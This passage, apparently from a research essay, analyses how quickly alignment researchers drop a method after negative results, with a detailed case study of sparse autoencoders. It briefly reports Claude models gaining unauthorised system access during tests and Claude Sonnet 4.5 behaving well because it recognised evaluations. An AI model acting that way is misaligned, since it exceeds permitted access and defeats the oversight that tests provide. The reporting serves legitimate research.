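MATS's page for SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues' set of tests for SAEs, for example, lists 15 collaborators, including three alumni. The analyst would have to look up the alumni's cohort to date the start of the work. The project is also hard to classify because it compares more than 200 SAEs to help researchers improve the method, but found that better scores on the usual measures don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

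The numbers are small here too. If 10 of 60 projects in one cohort use a method and 5 of 60 in the next, its share has halved, but chance could easily produce that difference. Following individual mentors would help. A mentor who offered three SAE projects in one cohort and none in the next has probably changed priorities, and somebody could ask them why.

### Headcounts

The figure of about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, mentioned earlier, comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which compares it with about 300 in 2022. For the 2025 figure, he listed 70 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and research output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess of each one's FTEs. After he removed a duplicate, his guesses for the 67 active organisations totalled 604.

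The total is probably too low. It covers organisations that work on AI safety, so it leaves out researchers elsewhere who work on it part-time. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, whereas the dataset lists 30. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years and suggested that the current total might also be too low, by 50% to 100% if the pattern continued, which would make the real number roughly 900 to 1,200.

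Part of the upward revision came from a change of method. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025, he assumed that each had always had its current headcount. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010, although it could not have had that many in the early years.

The field's apparent doubling since 2022 depends on the counting method. The organisations in the 2025 dataset that were founded by 2022 have 386 FTEs, so under the newer method the field had 386 FTEs in 2022 and has grown by 56%. That 2022 figure is too high if those organisations have grown since then, and the older figure may have missed some organisations. The field clearly grew, but I wouldn't rely on either growth rate.

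The newer method would also hide a retreat from a topic. If an organisation cut its staff from 20 to 10 after a damaging result, the next edition of the dataset would list it with 10 people in every year, including the years before the result. Only an organisation that closed would appear as a loss.

The dataset also assigns each organisation just one category. Its 122 FTEs in interpretability include all 40 in Anthropic's entry, regardless of what those people study. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, so the decision by Smith and colleagues to cut back basic SAE work couldn't have changed any of the category totals. Measuring movement between methods would require a list of people with the method each one worked on in each year.

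### Staff pages and author affiliations

Archived staff pages are one way to start a list of team changes. If a person appears under interpretability in a January copy and under evaluations in a July copy, the move probably happened between those dates, unless the organisation was slow to update the page. With only those two copies, the best guess for the date is the midpoint, which could be off by three months either way. Many staff pages give only names and job titles, so a person can change methods without the page showing it.

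Author affiliations usually show a job change later than staff pages do. Somebody who changes employer in January may publish a paper in June under the old affiliation, because the work was done there. Affiliations also don't show when somebody changes topic without changing employer, which is probably common in large laboratories.

These sources are more useful together. The dates of a person's last paper on the old method, their first on the new one and any change on the staff page should give a reasonable range for when they switched. A short email asking them when they switched might be more accurate than all of these.

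### Anthropic's move of 150 engineers

An announcement can come months after the change it describes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 31 August, the company described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These dates alone do not establish that the company moved them within a month of the incidents.

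The security effort behind the move began in early April, almost four months before the disclosure. The move was temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Many of the engineers had probably gone back by the time Anthropic published the number.

News reports differed on when the move began. Fortune (2026) correctly reported that it had started in April. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* used the present tense, as if the company were only now starting to second the engineers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the pauses that followed the incidents and also described the reallocation in the present tense. An analyst who relied on either of the last two articles could easily date the move almost five months too late.

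Using the date of the incidents themselves would cause a different mistake, because the staff move could then look like an instant response. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The staff move happened at nearly the same time as the April incident, but it couldn't have been a response because Anthropic didn't yet know about the incident.

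Anthropic gives other reasons for the April move. Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, its staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale, and its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. These developments were gradual, so there is no single event from which to measure a lag.

The incidents did lead to some fast changes. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused some of the riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. By 31 August it had built new monitoring systems, resumed both sets of tests and restarted most of the training. This was less than six weeks after it began checking its records, so a quarterly indicator could have missed the whole response.

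A damaging result about an alignment method is unlikely to produce such a fast response. Managers can order engineers to fix a security problem, and everyone can see that further break-ins would be harmful. After a negative research result, people usually argue about whether the method has failed, and continuing to work on it does no obvious damage. The 150 engineers also came from product teams, so their move is weak evidence of how quickly alignment researchers change methods.

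### How much it costs to change direction

Scientists seem to need a lot of money before they will change what they study. Myers (2019) examined NIH calls that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He looked at which scientists applied, how much money was available and how closely the topic matched their earlier work. He used this to estimate how much extra money would make up for a topic being further from that work.

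Scientists would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a change that is common in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. The $4 million is an expected value, so a one-in-five chance of winning $3 million is worth only $600,000.

Larger grants attract more applicants, but a close match between the grant's topic and a scientist's earlier work matters far more. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic has about 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile does.

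Myers tested whether the grants changed what scientists studied by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If the same happened in alignment, researchers who left a method for a well-funded alternative might return to it when the grant ended.

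The dollar figures probably don't carry over to alignment. Biomedical scientists may need new equipment, animals or patients to change topic, whereas a researcher who moves from SAEs to linear probes can often keep the same models and much of the same code. The estimate also includes preferences, so a scientist who dislikes the new topic will look expensive to move even if the change would be easy.

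A change can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers also finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

Researchers who change direction tend to have less impact with their new work, and the drop is larger the further they move. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern across fields, career stages and funding situations, including during the COVID-19 pandemic. Together with Myers's results, this suggests that most researchers who leave a failed alignment method will choose something close to it. Someone who trained SAEs is more likely to try another way of interpreting models than to switch to AI governance.

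### How drug companies respond to rivals' failures

The most direct evidence on how fast organisations drop a research project after somebody else's failure comes from the drug industry. Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) measures whether companies were more likely to end a project soon after a competitor ended a related one. It covers 10,639 projects, each one drug for one disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works.

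The response depended on how similar the two projects were:

| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate of ending projects, within two quarters |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

The closest failures had an effect only in the first six months. Citations respond to failed replications much more slowly, and the effect seems to build up over years. Krieger also found no sign that companies ended more projects in the three quarters before the announcement, so the news probably hadn't leaked much.

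The response was fast but small in absolute terms. Companies ended an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter. If that rate rises by 109% for two quarters, they end about 5% of the affected projects in those six months instead of about 2.4%. Krieger could detect such a small difference because he had data on thousands of projects. If 40 alignment teams used a method and responded as these companies did, about one extra team would drop it in the first six months.

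Some companies gave a rival's failure as their reason for stopping trials. In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition. Statements like these are much stronger evidence that the failure led to the decision than the timing is.

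The weaker response to failures in other diseases has a rough parallel in alignment. If SAEs fail to detect harmful requests, a team using them for that purpose has good reason to stop, while a team using them to study how models do arithmetic may reasonably continue. Researchers measuring a response should therefore look first at the teams whose work is most like what failed.

Companies in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials before approval, did not detectably respond to phase II failures. Krieger's explanation is that they had already learned enough about their own drugs. Alignment teams with strong results of their own may also discount someone else's negative result, sometimes rightly.

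Drug companies have a stronger financial reason to stop than most alignment researchers, because every quarter of a trial is expensive. They can also assign staff to another project without asking each scientist to find a new topic and new funding. But an alignment project is much smaller, and abandoning it doesn't require writing off a billion-dollar acquisition, so it's hard to say which group should move faster.

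Even in this industry, official records miss many abandoned projects. Among projects with enough time to reach an outcome, companies formally ended 37% and moved 20% to phase III. The other 43% stayed listed in phase II for up to eight years. Krieger calls many of these zombies because companies reported no progress for long periods but never announced an end. His overall results were similar when he also counted such projects as ended. In alignment too, an analyst should decide in advance how long a project can go without a paper, a code update or a new member before it counts as abandoned.

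## Other causes that can look like a response

Some drug companies cited a rival's failure as a reason for ending a trial. Most researchers who change topic probably don't publish their reasons, so an analyst who sees fewer papers on a method after a damaging result has to rule out other causes.

### New models draw researchers away from older topics

New AI models bring new problems, tools and jobs, and they can arrive just as critics are attacking an older method. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban collected 80,814 papers that five AI conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025.

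The conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, and the share about language models grew from at most 4% to 19%. A topic outside language models could therefore have lost about 16% of its share of all papers without any damaging result, even if its share of the papers not about language models stayed the same.

Machine translation lost far more than that. At ACL, a language-processing conference, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019, and the number has been roughly flat since 2022. ACL accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the topic's share fell by nearly two-thirds. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports flat or declining numbers for machine translation in a separate collection of 104,482 papers.

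Booms also tend to end without bad news. Khanbayov and Kurban flagged 71 topics that were new, spreading between conferences and growing very quickly as of 2022. Only 19 tripled their 2022 count within three years. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on separate devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, while the conferences as a whole grew 2.3-fold. If a booming method's growth slows after a damaging result, the slowdown may just be the usual end of a boom.

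The best controls for a method that studies language models are other such methods, because the surge in language model research may be increasing paper counts for all of them. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, went from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. With growth that fast, a method within the field could lose many of its researchers and still gain papers.

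### Newcomers can hide departures

Say 100 research groups work on a method and each publishes one paper every six months. After a damaging result, 20 groups leave and 30 new ones enter. The six-month count rises from 100 papers to 110, although a fifth of the original groups have left.

Tracking the original 100 groups separates departures from arrivals. Their output falls from 100 papers to 80, and newcomers add 30. The drop shows how people who knew the method responded. The 30 new papers show that the method still attracts researchers, who may not have heard about the result or may have come to fix the problem. Some departures are normal. If 15 of every 100 groups working on similar methods left in the same six months, the damaging result would explain only about five of the 20 departures.

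*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed individual researchers through a much larger change, the shift from statistical machine learning to deep learning after 2012. It tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and measured how closely each year's papers at those conferences, until 2022, resembled the same author's earlier ones. Researchers who had been successful before, or who belonged to established teams, changed more slowly. If alignment is similar, the best-known developers of a method may be among the last to leave it.

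The study also shows how much work an author panel takes. Many researchers share a name, so Bao and colleagues matched people by email address, affiliation and Google Scholar profile, and a manual check of 100 authors confirmed 96% of the matches. The main data left out papers from ICLR, which was founded in 2013, so authors who began publishing there could seem to have become less productive, but adding their ICLR papers didn't change the main conclusions. The models that use the similarity score cover only about 2,800 of the authors, presumably because the score requires papers from at least two different years.

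The share of an author's papers that concern the method is a better measure of movement than a yes-or-no record of whether the author switched. A yes-or-no measure would miss most movement, because authors rarely leave a topic all at once. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that academics almost never switch direction completely after tenure, and instead add new topics to their old ones. A yes-or-no measure could also exaggerate movement. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes a definition under which an author switches whenever two consecutive papers fall into different topic clusters, so someone who alternates between two methods for ten years would count as switching with every paper.

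That share can also fall for reasons unrelated to the result, such as researchers publishing in more fields. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the average number of fields in which a scientist publishes rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. If alignment researchers are spreading out in the same way, the share of their work on almost any method will decline, so the panel needs comparison authors from other topics.

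### Money and cheaper tools

A funder that starts a large programme on a rival topic can draw researchers away from a method whether or not they believe the criticism of it. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026) finds that the mix of subjects in world science normally changes slowly. It changed abruptly after September 2001, especially in physics and engineering, which is consistent with the decade of rising defence research funding that began then. Alignment research lost a large donor within days when FTX collapsed.

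An analyst could compare groups that use the same method but have different funders to see whether they abandon it because of funding or because of the damaging result. If only the groups that depend on one funder abandon the method, funding is the more likely cause. If groups with secure university salaries abandon it at the same rate, the damaging result becomes a more plausible cause.

Researchers may also switch methods because new tools make one easier to use. Bao and colleagues recount that researchers had discussed deep neural networks for decades but widely considered them computationally impractical until graphics processors solved that problem. In alignment, a laboratory can make a method much easier to use in a day by releasing code or trained components. A release for the criticised method may attract newcomers who hide the departures, while a release for a rival may draw researchers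 away because the rival has become easier to use.

Most papers say which tools they used, so an analyst can separately count those that rely on the newly released tool. If these papers make up almost all of a rise, the tool probably caused it. For departures, the analyst can check whether researchers who moved to the rival method used its new tool, and whether they started using the method before or after the tool's release.

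### New names, new rules and missing papers

The renaming problem occurred at ACL, where the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 and the broader label "large language models" then absorbed it. Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,720 papers in 2025 with any keyword containing "language model", but only about 1,296 under the label "large language models". Checking whether authors who used the old label later use the new one would reveal a change of vocabulary.

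Preprint servers also change their rules. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators (Cohen, 2026), so a monthly count of such papers there would have fallen sharply. arXiv now takes review articles in computer science only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reports. From 1 October 2026, arXiv also limits each submitter to two new papers a month. Rules like these usually affect many topics on the same date, so control topics from the same server should reveal them.

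Gaps in a database can also look like a shift in research effort. Xue and colleagues list 9,596 papers from the main machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 7,269 in 2025, a fall of 24%. Khanbayov and Kurban's figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rise by 39% over the same period, to 12,391. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 7,105 papers in 2025, so Xue and colleagues' database was probably missing that year's NeurIPS papers.

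Xue and colleagues classify topics as growing or declining partly by comparing 2025 with 2023. Their whole collection shrinks by 13% between those years, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would appear to decline. Anyone using the data to study responses to the damaging results of early 2025 could mistake this decline for a response. Comparing the totals with each conference's own list of accepted papers would catch the error.

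### Work and results that outsiders can't see

A company can stop publishing about a method and keep working on it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning. Companies may have brought more of the work in-house, or academics may have found other partners, so this is only weak evidence of hidden research.

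If a company's papers on other topics fall in number as steeply as its papers on the criticised method, a stricter publication policy is the likely cause. If only papers on the criticised method disappear, researchers have probably moved to other work, although the company might also have decided that this method was worth keeping secret.

When results circulate privately, researchers can respond before publication, as some social psychologists probably did. To tell this apart from a decline that was happening anyway, an analyst can group researchers by how closely connected they are to the team that found the problem. Colleagues and recent co-authors would hear first. Private news is a good explanation if they begin leaving four months before publication and everybody else begins two months after it, but not if both groups begin at the same time.

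### More papers for the same amount of work

AI assistance can make paper counts an unreliable measure of effort. If researchers spend 20% less time on a method but AI helps them produce 25% more papers per hour, the number of papers stays the same.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi (2026) searched the monthly counts for changes in the growth rate and found one between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December to September, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend.

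The increase was largest in mathematics, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi attributes about 67% of this growth to a larger number of authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Counting authors instead of papers would therefore not have removed the effect.

By contrast, Contaldi found no break in 2026 in arXiv's main AI category or its language-processing category, which is reassuring for counts of alignment papers. But these categories had been growing by 44% to 47% a year since 2022, and that trend would already include any gradual help from AI.

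Contaldi's evidence is timing and differences between fields, so it can't prove that AI caused the increase. The paper is also a preprint, and an AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi estimates that this would otherwise have taken at least a week. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends had continued with few detectable breaks. Their data end just as the increase Contaldi found begins, so the two findings are compatible.

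AI assistance could also change each topic's share of papers. In theoretical particle physics, growth in submissions rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. If alignment follows the same pattern, theoretical topics could gain share from experimental ones even if no researcher changed topic. Control topics should therefore involve the same kind of work as the criticised method.

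AI could raise or lower the number of papers on a method, depending on which part of research it helps with. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) presents a model in which researchers become choosier about projects when AI helps them identify the best ones. When AI mainly speeds up analysis and writing, they may publish a larger fraction of what they investigate.

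### A dispute about dating changes from an author's own papers

AI's effect on individual output is hard to measure for a reason that also affects studies of researchers changing topic. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used a detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. It dated each author's adoption of AI to the first month with such an abstract and estimated that output then rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background.

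Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from the first flagged paper creates a rise by itself. The month before that paper can't contain a flagged paper, and months without one tend to have few papers, so later months look productive by comparison. When they flagged papers at random, they still got an average post-adoption coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.36 with a real detector.

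The original researchers, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They compared the output of authors the detector had flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the increase, and this comparison has no control group, so general growth in submissions could explain part of it. Some association probably remains after correcting the dating error, but its size is uncertain.

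An analyst who dated a researcher's departure from SAEs by their first paper on linear probes could see a jump in output when nothing had changed. Suppose an author publishes at random intervals and has always written 30% of their papers on probes. In the month before the first probe paper that the analyst observes, there are no probe papers by definition, so the author's expected output is 30% below normal. When output returns to normal, it seems to jump by 43%, even though the author never switched topics. Using the date of the damaging result for every author avoids this.

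### Several events close together

Damaging results can arrive close together, as they did for SAEs, so that the responses to them overlap. Contaldi's arXiv series shows how easily an analyst can credit the wrong event. A model that allowed one break in the series after the pandemic placed that break between October 2022 and February 2023, which fits the release of ChatGPT on 30 November. When Contaldi allowed a second break, the first moved to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. This earlier break coincided with the end of a slump after the pandemic, and the data can't separate the two.

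For most clusters, it is safer to treat all the results as one event and report the lag as a range. If the first result appeared in January, the last in April and the decline began in July, the lag is between three and six months.

Sometimes the results concern different uses of a method, and each group of researchers should respond mainly to the one closest to its own work, as drug companies did. If all the groups leave after the first result, the later results probably weren't necessary to make them leave.

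### Critics choose when to test a method

A decline can also lead to the damaging result. When researchers begin to doubt a method, some test it, and their paper appears after the decline has started. The bacterial theory of ulcers is a possible case, since very few papers mentioned bacteria even before Palmer's study.

Critics may prefer to examine popular methods, because negative results about them attract more attention. They would then tend to publish near the peak of a boom, shortly before growth in research on the method would have slowed anyway. The slowdown would follow the criticism without being a response to it.

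Matching control topics on their earlier growth as well as their size solves part of this problem. A stronger comparison is with methods that passed critics' tests, because critics chose those too. If papers fall by 25% in the year after a failed test and by 15% after a passed one, most of the fall isn't due to failure. However, passing a test may itself attract researchers, which would make failure look more harmful than it is. Examples may also be scarce, because critics have less reason to publish a test that the method passed.

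### The strongest feasible design

The best available design would follow the same authors over time, compare them with authors from matched topics, and record why later papers cite the method. The researchers would fix in advance the event date, the control topics, the rule for choosing authors, and the smallest change worth detecting.

The main group would contain everyone who had written, say, at least two papers developing the method in the two years before the result. The researchers would choose comparison authors from three or four other topics by the same rule. People who have just written two papers on a topic will, on average, write fewer on it later, even without a damaging result, and using one rule for both groups makes this decline cancel out. The comparison topics should resemble the method in size, earlier growth, type of work and dependence on particular funders.

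For each author i and period t, let s_it be the share of the author's papers that develop their original topic. The model is

s_it = a_i + g_t + d·M_i·P_t + e_it

Here a_i is the author's usual share, g_t is the change that affects everyone in period t, and e_it is noise. M_i equals 1 for authors in the main group and 0 for the others, and P_t equals 1 after the damaging result. The estimate of interest is d, the extra change among authors who used the criticised method. If AI helps an author write more papers on every topic equally, the share stays the same.

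Such a study needs a lot of authors. Suppose each one writes four papers a year, and 60% of them concern the original topic before the result. Comparing one year before with one settled year afterwards, and treating the papers as independent, the number of authors needed in each group for 80% power is roughly:

| Extra fall in the share | One-year comparison | First change dated to a single quarter |
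|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 190 | 470 |
| 20 percentage points | 47 | 118 |

Co-authors share papers, so the real numbers would be higher. McAleese counted about 122 full-time equivalents at organisations focused on interpretability, and only some of them would work on any one method, along with academics elsewhere. A study of a single alignment method could probably detect a large retreat but not a small one, and it would be hard to tell in which quarter the retreat began.

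The citation part covers people outside the original list. Two readers would record whether each citing paper builds on the method, mentions it as background or criticises it. They wouldn't see publication dates, so they couldn't sort papers to fit the result they expect. If the original authors leave but the number of papers building on the method holds steady, newcomers have replaced them.

Some authors will publish nothing after the result, perhaps because they joined a laboratory that keeps its work private. The plan should say in advance how to treat them. If 20 of 100 authors have visibly moved to other topics and 15 have published nothing, between 20% and 35% have left, and the study should report that range unless the researchers can ask the 15.

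## Sparse autoencoders after the negative results of 2025

Several teams published damaging results about SAEs between October 2024 and February 2026. One leading team announced in March 2025 that it was cutting back on SAE research, and interpretability researchers still disagree about how many others followed. No published study seems to count SAE papers by month or trace citations to the papers that introduced the method. Researchers can date the decisions of a few teams but cannot yet say how fast the field as a whole responded.

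### What SAEs promised

As a language model reads text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, its activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one of them often responds to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, with each concept as a direction in the space of activations. An SAE tries to recover those directions by approximating each activation vector x as

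x ≈ Σ_j z_j · d_j

where d_j is a direction and z_j is how strongly it is active. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − Σ_j z_j · d_j‖² + λ · Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second pushes most of the z_j to zero, so only a few directions describe each input. A typical SAE for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions, of which perhaps one or two hundred are active at a time.

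A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it should detect, but an SAE needs only activations, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts a model uses. Some hoped that SAEs would eventually list all of a model's concepts, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for.

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models in 2023. GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, lists an open-source replication of Anthropic's work on 23 October 2023 and the launch of Neuronpedia, a platform for SAE research, on 25 March 2024. Researchers then scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. By amplifying a single feature, Anthropic made a version of Claude that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and briefly released it.

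Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda, who it says leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and was mentoring many young researchers. If that's right, one person changing his mind could have redirected many other people's work.

### The results that damaged the case

In October 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy reported mixed success in making a model forget dangerous knowledge by suppressing SAE features. This was the earliest of the negative results that DeepMind's team later cited. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs at steering a model's output.

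The same month, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for SAEs measure what researchers thought they did, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They had a second language model describe each SAE feature, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random copies, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as the trained models.

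SAEs may still find something real. In every layer, features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few specific words, whereas features from trained models became more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores alone don't show that an SAE has found learned computation. Garriga-Alonso thinks the result mainly shows that automated descriptions are still bad, so researchers disagree about whether it damages the case for SAEs.

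*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., February 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built directly on activations. Some SAE classifiers appeared to do better, but their advantage shrank when the activation classifiers could also combine information from the whole text.

On 26 March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test on a safety task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Both sets included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the test set used different ones. The team had expected a classifier restricted to a few SAE features to ignore superficial patterns and so cope better with new prompts, but an ordinary linear probe did better.

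The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations. The SAE classifiers improved but still didn't match the probe.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to discover that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed those differences before the test; otherwise the linear probe might have learned to rely on them. But the team thought it could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

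In the discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test is weak evidence about SAEs themselves, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that perform better on new data. A member of the team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the relevant concept, and added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment.

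Marks is probably right that the probing test alone is weak evidence. His objection matters less for the team's decision, which was also based on failures at other tasks and known flaws in the features. Smith and colleagues were especially worried by how hard it had been to find any convincing case where SAEs beat simpler methods.

### When did DeepMind's response begin?

Smith and colleagues considered their probing results "not enough to pivot on their own". Work by Farrell, Wu and Kantamneni also influenced them, so their response time has several possible starting points.

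The team's doubts also predate most of these papers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the end of 2025, Nanda (2025) said that his team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he had learned little in the first half of that year. The team had been trying to improve scores without knowing whether the scores mattered. It began to ask what SAEs were useful for apparently around the middle of 2024.

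| Possible starting point | Date | Time until the announcement of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The team asks what SAEs are useful for | around mid-2024 | about nine months |
| Farrell, Lau and Conmy on removing knowledge | October 2024 | five months |
| Wu and colleagues on steering; Heap and colleagues on random models | January 2025 | two months |
| Kantamneni and colleagues on probing | February 2025 | one month |
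| The team's own probing test | 26 March 2025 | none |

Conmy is an author of both the October 2024 paper and the DeepMind post, so at least one member of the team knew about the paper's negative result before the public did. The end date is also uncertain. One participant in the discussion, apparently a co-author, wrote that he had done little mechanistic interpretability since the project's initial experiments. He had moved on before his team announced anything, so his lag is negative when measured from the post.

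Even for one team with an unusually detailed public record, then, the lag could be anything from zero to nine months.

### What the team changed

The team became less interested in understanding and improving SAEs, and planned to explore other areas, at least in the short term. It named model diffing (comparing models before and after further training), studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

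Smith and colleagues still kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. They praised a new variant called Matryoshka SAEs, which tries to fix some of the method's flaws, but were much less keen on further small improvements in reconstruction.

Garriga-Alonso describes the decision more simply, saying the team stopped working on SAEs and switched to probes. Probes did well in the team's test, but the team didn't name them among its new directions. An analyst who coded the decision from his summary would record that the team left SAEs entirely and would get its new topic wrong.

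The next dated statement came around 1 December 2025, when Nanda published two posts on what he calls pragmatic interpretability. He said his team would now choose problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by how well they do on measurable tasks. He no longer expected to reverse-engineer models almost completely. He said SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

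This was a broader change than the one in March. Part of the argument for it came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in misalignment tests because it could detect that they were tests. Researchers weakened this detection by subtracting the difference between the model's activations for two contrasting prompts, without trying to reverse-engineer the model. The two announcements are more like separate decisions, the second of which had additional causes, so the eight months between them don't measure a delay in responding to the SAE results.

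Nanda also said that his team tries to review exploratory projects after two weeks. A team that works this way can move people to other projects long before it publishes a change of strategy, so its announcements probably lag behind its work.

### Tests in 2026

Researchers kept testing SAEs after DeepMind cut back. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions to check which ones SAEs recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would have taken as a fairly good sign.

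They then compared ordinary SAEs on real models with versions in which part of the SAE was random. The restricted versions did nearly as well:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction score, at least, appears to come from a version that was only partly random. Its directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves plenty of room to learn something in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, if the usual measures barely distinguish this version from an ordinary SAE, they can't establish that the ordinary SAE has found a model's true concepts.

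Another audit, from July 2026, checked whether features that closely match a known concept also respond to it. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the matched features never became active when the concept was present, compared with up to 77% in a badly trained one.

In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that an SAE trained on a tenth of the usual data scored 0.797 on a probing test, compared with 0.805 for one trained on all of it. According to the paper, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that the two SAEs have learned the same features.

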